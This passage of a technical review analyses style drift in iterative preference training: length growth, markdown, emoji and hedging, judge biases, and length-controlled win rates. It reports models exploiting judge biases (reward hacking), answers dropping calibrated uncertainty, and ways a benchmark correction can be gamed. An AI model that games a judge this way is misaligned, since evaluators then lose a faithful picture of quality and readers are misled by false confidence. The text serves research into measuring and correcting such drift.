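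| Round | Normal, moving reference | Gamma, moving reference | Normal, fixed reference | Gamma, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,125 | 1,143 | 1,125 | 1,143 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,333 | 1,125 | 1,143 |
| 3 | 1,375 | 1,600 | 1,125 | 1,143 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,125 | 1,143 |
| 5 | 1,625 | 2,667 | 1,125 | 1,143 |

If answer lengths follow a gamma distribution, the average length grows by 14% in the first round and 33% in the fifth, even though the judge never changes. In the eighth round the formula no longer gives a finite average, and only a cap on answer length would stop the growth.

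The acceleration comes from the spread of the lengths. For a small push, the change in average length over one round is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{\beta}$$

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance among the policy's current answers to a prompt. In the normal case the variance stays at $500^2$, so every round adds the same amount. In the gamma case, shifting weight to the right tail also raises the variance, so the next round has more to work with. The formula has another consequence. If better answers tend to be longer, so that $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, q)$ is positive, answers grow even under a judge with no length bias. That part of the growth is not style drift.

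The bias in this example is very small. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, $\lambda$ is 0.00005, and an extra 1,000 characters raise the reward by 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with this bias would prefer the longer of two equally good answers 51% of the time if they differed by 1,000 characters. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.25 among answers to the same prompt, its correlation with length is 0.1, close to the average that Fein and colleagues found, and length explains 1% of the variation in reward.

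#### Where real training differs

The example simplifies real training, which stops after one or a few passes over the data, well before it reaches the optimal policy. Real training also uses a finite set of prompts and one set of parameters for all of them, so it can't adjust the answers to each prompt separately. In addition, DPO normally gives a pair that the judge barely decided the same label as a clear win, so the push can be stronger than would be expected from the judge's scores. For these reasons, $\lambda/\beta$ is hard to predict in a real run.

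The bonus for each additional character is also unlikely to stay constant. In SPPO, Wu and colleagues replace the reward in the update's exponent with the probability that an answer beats the current policy's answers. This probability can't exceed 1, so even a very long answer gains only a limited amount in one round, and the average length stays finite. The pressure toward length continues, however, because the next round compares answers with those of the new policy, which writes longer ones.

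Among the measured runs, the self-rewarding one resembles the gamma case, and SPPO on Mistral-7B is closer to the normal case. IPO fits neither because of its sudden jump in round 2. The derivation explains why a weak, constant bias can have a growing effect, and it predicts less growth with a fixed reference. Experiments on restarting from earlier models are relevant to that prediction.

### Choosing the best and worst answers

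Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one strengthens the length signal, because any trait that correlates with the score, such as length, differs more between these two than between two random answers.

The expected length margin is easy to calculate if scores and lengths follow normal distributions. It equals the score–length correlation, times the standard deviation of length, times the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores. Measured in standard deviations, that gap is 1.13 for two answers, 2.06 for four and 2.70 for seven. With a standard deviation of 500 characters, the margins are:

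| Answers per prompt | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.17 | Correlation 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 96 | 406 |
| 4 | 103 | 175 | 741 |
| 7 | 135 | 230 | 974 |

The first column uses the average size of the correlations Fein and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval, the second uses the highest of these, and the third uses the correlation Singhal and colleagues reported for WebGPT. Going from two answers to seven multiplies the margin by 2.4 in every column.

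The same selection widens the quality gap by the same factor, which is why developers use it. It therefore makes both signals clearer to the model in training without making length more important relative to quality. At a correlation of 0.10, the chosen answer is the longer of the pair 53% of the time with two answers per prompt, 56% with four and 58% with seven.

Models can learn a much stronger bias toward length than a small imbalance in their training data would suggest. In the preference data of Singhal and colleagues, the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models trained on these pairs reached the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 described above, and the highest came from WebGPT, which had the smallest imbalance.

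To see how this happened, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence in each training pair. The models learned little from most pairs. Their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, as did the great majority of their confident errors. Length is easy to learn, while the reasons for human preferences are often subtle. DPO trains a policy instead of a reward model, but it fits the same kind of pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it may overlearn length in a similar way.

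*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a self-rewarding scheme in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct generates seven answers per prompt and judges them itself. The paper attributes what it calls "length explosion" to the judge's length bias when the highest-scored answer is paired with the lowest-scored one. The researchers also tried an external judge, Starling-RM-34B, the reward model used in the training where Liu and colleagues observed fourfold growth. After one round with Starling, the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.6%, while the model that judged its own answers reached 27.9%. The researchers suspect that Starling's length bias was responsible, but they did not test this separately.

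### Pairs that are nearly alike

Self-generated answers create a further problem because two samples from one model often have almost the same content. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between chosen and rejected answers with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Similarity averaged 0.86 for pairs that Mistral-7B wrote itself and 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from several models.

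Mistral's own chosen and rejected answers were also almost equally likely under the model, with average log-probabilities of −107.8 and −110.4, compared with −361.5 and −461.1 for the UltraFeedback answers. A judge has little basis for ranking two such similar texts, yet DPO still trains the policy to favor one over the other. Shen and colleagues suspect that this distorts the training signal and leads to long, uninformative answers.

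The judge's preference can stay strong even when the answers are alike. Chen and colleagues compared PairRM's estimated win probabilities with the similarity of the answers. Two answers with nearly the same meaning should each have about a 50% chance of winning, but PairRM often gave one a clear advantage even at similarities above 0.9. SPPO uses these probabilities as training targets, so an arbitrary preference can cause a large update.

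When a judge can't separate two answers by quality but must pick a winner, it has to choose on some other basis. In an experiment by Zarei and colleagues, that basis was often position. When the summaries were nearly equal in length, reversing their order changed which one won in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In training pairs, where lengths do differ, length could decide the winner in the same way. The effects of random choices would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but those of a consistent preference for the longer answer would not.

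But nobody has yet shown that overconfidence about similar pairs makes answers longer. S-SPPO gives these pairs less weight, yet its answers were longer than SPPO's. S-SPPO also adds a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. Still, the result counts against near-identical pairs as a main cause of length growth.

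### Length inside the DPO loss

The loss may add a length effect of its own. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio in DPO is a sum over tokens:

$$\Delta(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If every token's probability changes by the same percentage, an answer twice as long has twice the total change in log-probability.

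Suppose that training has made every token in both answers 1% less likely, and that one answer has 400 tokens and the other 200. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value inside $\sigma$ is −0.20 if the chosen answer is the longer one and +0.20 if it is the shorter one. DPO gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer has the lower implicit reward, so the weight is 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the longer answer won, even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

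Probabilities often fall during DPO. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made rejected answers less likely but barely changed the probability of chosen ones. But the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. The two weights would swap if all tokens became more likely, and a long rejected answer contributes more tokens to the update than a short one, which pushes against length.

The evidence that the loss function causes this growth is also mixed. Shen and colleagues name the DPO loss as a possible cause and cite *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Park and colleagues (2024), for the same problem in one-off DPO. The loss also mattered in the comparison of DPO, IPO and SPPO on one base model, where IPO's answers grew about twice as much as the others under the same ranker. But when Shen and colleagues tried SimPO, a loss that divides by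 the number of tokens, answers became much longer than with the other losses they tested. If the sum over tokens were the main cause, this division should have reduced the growth.

### When the judge changes too

The derivation above assumes a fixed judge. In self-rewarding training, the judge can drift as well.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives the clearest measurements. In this scheme, one model answers the prompt, judges the answer by writing an assessment with a score out of 5, and then acts as a meta-judge by comparing two of its own assessments of the same answer. The preferred assessments become training data intended to make the model a better judge.

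When two assessments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it chose whichever assessment came first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices made the judge score more highly, and its average score on a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds.

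The judge became somewhat more accurate over the same period. Its agreement with GPT-4's pairwise rankings rose from 51.5% before the first round to 55.1% after the second. A judge can therefore improve overall while a bias grows much faster than in the fixed-judge example.

These are biases toward high scores and first positions, and the researchers did not report how the judge's length bias changed. They did report that answers increasingly approached the maximum score as training went on, which made further improvement hard to detect. When quality scores are close together, a small length bonus can decide more of the rankings. The meta-judge also preferred long assessments. Since the same model writes both assessments and answers, the researchers warned that training on long assessments could make its outputs more verbose in general, and they filtered out pairs in which the preferred assessment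 was too long.

A judge that changes with the policy can also push toward short answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a simplified form of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy. The model rewards whatever it already considers likely. In the notation used here, the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

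With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling. An answer that starts out twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. If the judge stayed fixed at the original model's log-probabilities, the answer would be only 16 times as likely after three rounds, because each round would double the ratio instead of squaring it.

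Fu and colleagues assume that all answers have the same length, so their results don't address length growth. If lengths varied, this reward would tend to favor short answers, because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability. Shen and colleagues measured an average log-probability of about −0.27 per token for Mistral's own answers. At that rate, a 200-token answer would receive a reward of −54 and a 400-token answer −108. Repeated rounds would then shorten the answers faster than they would with a fixed judge that had the same initial preference.

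## Do markdown, emoji and hedging build up in the same way?

Markdown, emoji and hedging don't all build up in the same way. Use of bold type and lists can grow over rounds as length does, although the main experiment that tracked them used a deliberately biased reward model. Emoji use could increase or decrease, because some judges reward emoji and others penalize them. Hedging seems more likely to decrease than to build up, since most judges score it lower, but no published study appears to count hedges in each round.

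Most of the evidence measures a judge's bias at a single point in time. Such a bias creates pressure for drift, but only measurements over several rounds can show whether drift happens.

### How judges react to each trait

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers from several open models to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For each trait, they took 200 answers that had it and made a copy of each with the trait removed. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the trait about 50% of the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred that version, counting each tie as half.

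| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Openings like "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B (compares two answers) | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
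| OffsetBias-RM (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta (DPO model used as a reward model) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

With 200 pairs, a result between about 43% and 57% could be chance. Six of the seven judges clearly favor bold, and five favor lists. Zephyr's figure for lists is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 82%. The judges disagree much more about emoji, exclamation marks and friendly openings. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic reward all six traits.

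OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

Adding bold type to an answer can also reverse a ranking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but ranked A higher when A had bold type and the same content.

Newer judges show similar preferences. Soumik compared markdown answers with plain prose with the same content, using the same scale as in the padding test (0 means no preference). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored markdown but showed no preference for padding, so a judge that doesn't favor padding can still push a policy toward formatting.

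Whether this preference is a bias depends on what readers want, and the human evidence conflicts. In Soumik's study, two annotators chose markdown in only 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a larger sample, with 100 pairs and three votes on each, and found that people chose structured answers over prose about as often as reward models, which did so 89.5% of the time. If readers like lists that much, some growth in lists is an improvement.

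### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data a reward model needs to acquire a preference for a trait. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed the answers that contained the trait. They then added a few pairs in which the answer with the trait beat a copy without it, and trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Preference for bold (%) | Preference for lists (%) |
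|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5 |

A hundred pairs were enough to give a reward model a clear preference for lists, and 500 were enough for a strong preference for bold. These pairs make the preference unusually easy to learn because the two answers differ only in formatting. In ordinary data, formatting varies together with content, so the model would probably need more examples to learn the same preference.

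### Bold and lists over three rounds

Zhang and colleagues then measured growth over rounds. They introduced both biases into one reward model, which preferred bold in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. Their starting policy was Llama-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model that used little formatting.

Three rounds of iterative DPO each used 20,000 new prompts with five answers per prompt, and the reference model was updated after every round. For comparison, an offline DPO run used all 60,000 prompts at once, with answers from the starting model only. Another run used PPO.

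The table gives the share of answers that contain each trait at the end of training. It also includes two models from other teams that started from the same fine-tuned model but used reward models without a planted bias.

| Model | Answers with bold (%) | Answers with lists (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
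| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 |

The paper plots the shares for each round and describes the model after round 1 as about as biased as the offline DPO model. Bold text therefore rose from 0.4% to roughly 4% of answers in the first round and to 27% over the next two rounds. Lists rose from 27% to roughly 45%, then to 56%.

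The late surge in bold could have happened without any increase in the bonus for it. As with length, the effect of a constant bonus compounds, multiplying a trait's odds by the same factor in every round. A factor of five would take a share of 0.4% to 2%, then 9%, then 33%. A rare trait can therefore look harmless for a round or two before it becomes common.

Measured quality improved at the same time. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 20.7%, then 28.3%, then 33.1%, and accuracy on the GSM8K math problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. But some of the gain in win rate may come from the bold type, because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred bold in nine out of ten test pairs, and the length correction does not adjust for formatting.

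Because the bias was planted, this experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training. RLHFlow's result suggests that an ordinary reward model can have the same effect, since the share of answers containing bold rose from 0.4% to 41.5% without any planted pairs. FsfairX, which was trained on the same project's preference data, preferred bold in 95.5% of the test pairs. However, the table covers only the start and end of RLHFlow's training, not how the use of bold changed in between.

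Different kinds of formatting don't always grow together. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares answers before and after reinforcement learning with several reward models. Training with an English reward model substantially increased headings, bold and list items. Training with a multilingual one increased headings, but in nearly every case it reduced bold and list items. A single "markdown score" would have hidden this difference. Because this is a single before-and-after comparison, it doesn't show how formatting grows over rounds.

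### Emoji

Whether a policy drifts toward or away from emoji depends on the judge. Adding emoji would help it with GPT-4 Turbo or Skywork-Critic. FsfairX chose the version with emoji in only 15% of pairs, so a policy trained against it would gain by dropping them. In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4 favored emoji but people did not.

Evidence that emoji use grows during preference training is weak. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model at Meta. The team regularly measured average answer length and the shares of answers with lists and with emoji. It also filtered out comparison pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to reward these traits. Because the team corrected for emoji throughout, its results can't show how much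 emoji use would have grown otherwise. Experiments on repeated self-training have also tracked emoji, but they are more relevant to the choice of starting model.

Post-training can also remove a trait. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in text from the instruction-tuned version. Again, this compares two models, not successive rounds.

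### Hedging, vagueness and politeness

Studies of hedging seem to contradict each other. Some find that judges penalize uncertainty, while others find that judges like noncommittal answers. Much of the conflict disappears once three kinds of language are separated:

- **Calibrated uncertainty** tells the reader how likely the answer is to be wrong. "I'm not certain, but I think it's Port Vila" is useful if the model uses such phrases mainly when it is likely to be wrong.
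- **Vagueness** means broad claims with little specific content. It needs no hedge words.
- **Politeness** softens the tone without changing the claim, as in "you might want to check the date".

#### Judges penalize explicit uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used questions about capital cities to test a public DeBERTa reward model, which Fein and colleagues also tested later. The model gave plain phrasings an average score of 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and uncertain ones −1.86. The responses were only these opening phrases, without a city, so the scores may not carry over to complete answers.

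*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to complete answers without changing whether they were right, then asked five LLM judges to grade them. When grading GPT-4's correct answers, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4o's rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4 Turbo was a partial exception, as its rate rose from 86.5% to 88.5%.

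Iterative training relies on comparisons between answers, and even GPT-4 Turbo penalized hedges when comparing them. It chose the correct answer over a wrong one 92.9% of the time when neither was hedged, but 86.3% of the time when only the correct one was. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so more often than not it preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one.

Recent reward models have the same weakness. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five gave the higher score to the one that expressed no doubt.

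People are less consistent in how they judge hedging. Human graders who checked answers against a reference were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But in the preference datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, uncertain phrases appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. The graders judged correctness, while the annotators chose the answer they preferred, which is the kind of judgment preference training uses.

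All of these biases were measured at a single point in time. They would push a policy toward plain statements, which could mislead readers. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty.

#### Judges reward vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions, mostly about language processing research. They compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many broad ones. On these pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, mostly because they preferred the vague answer more often than people did. LLM judges also favored vague answers more than people did.

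One of their examples shows why this doesn't conflict with the penalty for uncertainty. The vague answer, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being," contains no "may" or "perhaps" and sounds confident. A judge can penalize "I'm not sure" and still reward this answer. Under such a judge, hedge words could become rarer while answers became less informative, and counting hedge words would not reveal the loss of information.

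The evidence on politeness is thinner. Zhang and colleagues' results for openings like "Sure" range from 21% to 89%, so judges differ on friendly phrasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in about 75% to 85% of pairs, LLM judges preferred the answer that agreed with and flattered the user, while people did so about half the time. Neither group tested polite hedges such as "you might want to", so it is unknown whether these become more or less common across rounds.

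#### What training does to hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* also compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used uncertain phrases more often than confident ones, and the final models did the reverse. That fits the bias in judges. But each comparison spans a whole training process, so it can't show whether the shift grows from round to round.

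A more controlled experiment found no such shift. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that penalized hedges in the tests by Fein and colleagues. After 600 steps, the policy expressed about as much confidence as before, so a reward model's bias doesn't always shift the policy trained against it.

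When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, however, answers became shorter and more confident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Dropping hedges may be an easy way to shorten answers, although the experiment doesn't establish that this is why they became more confident. Developers who control length in each round should therefore also monitor how confident the answers sound.

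### Separating formatting from length

Formatting and length are hard to separate because each tends to increase the other. The markup itself adds little length. Ten bold spans add 40 characters, the markers and line breaks for ten list items add about 30, and three short headings add about 75. Together they add about 145 characters, or 7% of a 2,000-character answer, whereas answers in many of the training runs grew by 30% or more. Content probably has the larger effect, since lists make it easy to add items and long answers need headings more than short ones do.

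Separating the effects of formatting and length on a judge requires four versions of each answer with the same facts: short and plain, short and formatted, padded and plain, and padded and formatted. Comparing formatted with plain versions at each length shows the effect of formatting, and comparing padded with short versions shows the effect of length. The test should match formatted and plain versions by word count, not character count, so that markup doesn't count as length. *SteerRM* (2026) uses half of this design, with markdown and plain versions of the same content.

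A language model that rewrites an answer to add a trait may accidentally change other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the trait, and the second removes it from that version. They compare the two rewrites with each other because both reflect the rewriting model's tendencies.

Naturally occurring answers are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of answer pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much markdown. A reward model that picks the longer answer may favor length, formatting or both.

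Regression can divide the credit when the traits vary separately. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena changed after an adjustment for length and markdown. The method, which Arena describes, fits a logistic regression to the votes. Written out, it is approximately

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 d_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 d_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_3 d_{\text{lists}}$$

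where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $d$ is a difference between their answers, and each $\gamma$ measures how much that difference sways voters. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and sentiment. But if long answers nearly always have more lists, the regression can't tell reliably which of the two the voters liked.

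### Counting traits in each round

To track drift, developers can count each trait per 1,000 words on a fixed set of prompts:

1. Set aside several hundred varied prompts that never appear in training. After every round, generate answers to them with the same randomness and length limit.
2. Count headings, list items, bold spans, emoji and hedge words. Skip code blocks, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* does for its coding prompts, because "#" has a different meaning there.
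3. Remove the markup and count the words. Divide the total number of each trait by the total number of words, then multiply by 1,000. Averaging the rates of individual answers would give very short answers too much influence.
4. Report the average number per answer as well, because readers experience the total.
5. Compare chosen and rejected answers in the training pairs, as Nie and colleagues do. A gap there can reveal what the judge rewards before the policy changes.

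Simple rules can measure most of these features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold by counting double asterisks, which gives twice the number of bold spans. For hedges, a fixed word list gives comparable figures, but someone should read a sample to separate real uncertainty from politeness. On questions with known answers, developers can also check whether hedges appear more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Vagueness needs a separate measure, such as the number of specific claims per answer.

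#### A worked example

Suppose that the average answer doubles from 200 to 400 words over three rounds.

| Trait | Per answer, before | Per answer, after | Per 1,000 words, before | Per 1,000 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| List items | 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Bold spans | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Emoji | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedge words | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Every count per answer has doubled because the answers are twice as long, but the policy formats and hedges at the same rate as before. If list items had risen to 16 per answer, their density would have doubled to 40, and the policy would also have become more inclined to use lists.

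The share of answers that contain a trait can mislead in the same way. If emoji appear at random at a rate of one per 1,000 words, 18% of 200-word answers and 33% of 400-word answers contain at least one.

This matters for the three-round experiment because Zhang and colleagues report the share of answers with each kind of formatting, but not the answers' lengths. If bold passages appeared at random at a constant rate per word, answers would have to become about 85 times as long to raise the share with bold from 0.4% to 26.9%, so length can't plausibly explain the increase. For lists, answers would have to become only 2.6 times as long, which is close to the growth in the self-rewarding run. The evidence for a real change in formatting is therefore strong for bold but uncertain for lists.

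## How can style drift be told apart from real improvement?

Growth in length doesn't by itself show style drift, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected the judge's verdicts through information mass, so a judge that picks longer answers is often responding to additional content. A win rate doesn't show whether that content is useful, such as a missing step in a recipe, or repetitive, such as a third statement that exercise is healthy.

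Researchers deal with this either by adjusting the win rate statistically or by looking for evidence that length can't easily influence.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

To estimate the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, Dubois and colleagues start from the judge's existing verdicts. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$:

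$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in overall strength between the two models.
- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge.
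- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, which may be better at coding than at other tasks, for example. The $\psi$ terms measure how much difficulty affects each model's chances.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts. Keep these values fixed from then on.
2. Fit the remaining coefficients to the verdicts on the model under test.
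3. Set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and predict the model's chance of winning on each prompt.
4. Average the predictions.

Each model has its own fit, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier scores. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Suppose that the model term is −0.8, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is as long as the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is 31%. If the answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the chance rises to 42%. If it is one standard deviation shorter, the chance falls to 22%. The correction therefore lowers the score of a model that writes more than the baseline and raises the score of one that writes less.

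#### What the correction achieves

Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, so it could be due to chance.

Length control also made the benchmark harder to game. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed changed its plain win rate by about 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only about 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

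Controlling for length lowered some models on the leaderboard, including one trained with iterative DPO. That model, Snorkel AI's Mistral with PairRM picking the best of 16 answers, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, which writes shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

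Asking for detail still raised some models' scores after the length correction. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3% and an older GPT-4's from 30.2% to 33.8%, while Mixtral's stayed at about 23%. The extra detail may have made the answers better, or the correction may have been incomplete. A gain of three to five points between rounds is no larger than what some models get from one added sentence of instructions.

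### Where the correction can go wrong

The regression has no term for formatting. If a policy starts bolding key phrases without writing more, any advantage this brings with the judge is counted in the model term as strength. Some of the gain in the experiment with a planted bias may have arisen this way. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include terms for lists and other traits.

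The correction can also be too strict, because setting the lengths equal removes the benefit of useful additions as well as padding. If a new policy wins more often because it adds a necessary safety warning, the length-controlled win rate may understate the improvement.

The estimate also becomes less reliable when nearly all the model's answers are much longer or much shorter than the baseline's, because the data then include few comparisons near equal length. In the openchat-3.5 run of Liu and colleagues, the average answer grew to about 5,600 characters, some 3,550 more than the baseline's. If the length difference had a standard deviation of 1,500 characters, the tanh value would be 0.98 for a typical answer, 0.88 for one a standard deviation shorter and almost 1 for one a standard deviation longer. The regression would then predict results at equal length, where the value is 0, from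 data mostly between 0.88 and 1.

When nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the effect of length is also hard to separate from the model's overall strength. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of $\phi$, so the fit attributes results to the model first and to length only afterward. The correction is probably too small for such a model, which may be one reason openchat-3.5 scored so well despite its repetitive answers.

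The penalty is meant to prevent cheating, but it only partly succeeds. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to their short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

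LMSYS introduced its adjustment of Chatbot Arena votes, known as style control, in August 2024. The regression uses four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each one, it takes the relative difference between answers A and B:

$$d = \frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

A gap of 20 tokens therefore produces a small difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens ($|d| = 0.02$) and a much larger one between answers of 20 and 40 ($|d| = 0.33$). LMSYS then normalizes these values so the coefficients are comparable.

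Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that is relatively longer by that amount would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 because it then included part of the effect of length. An analysis of formatting alone would therefore overstate how much voters care about it.

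The adjustment changed the ranks of several models considerably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

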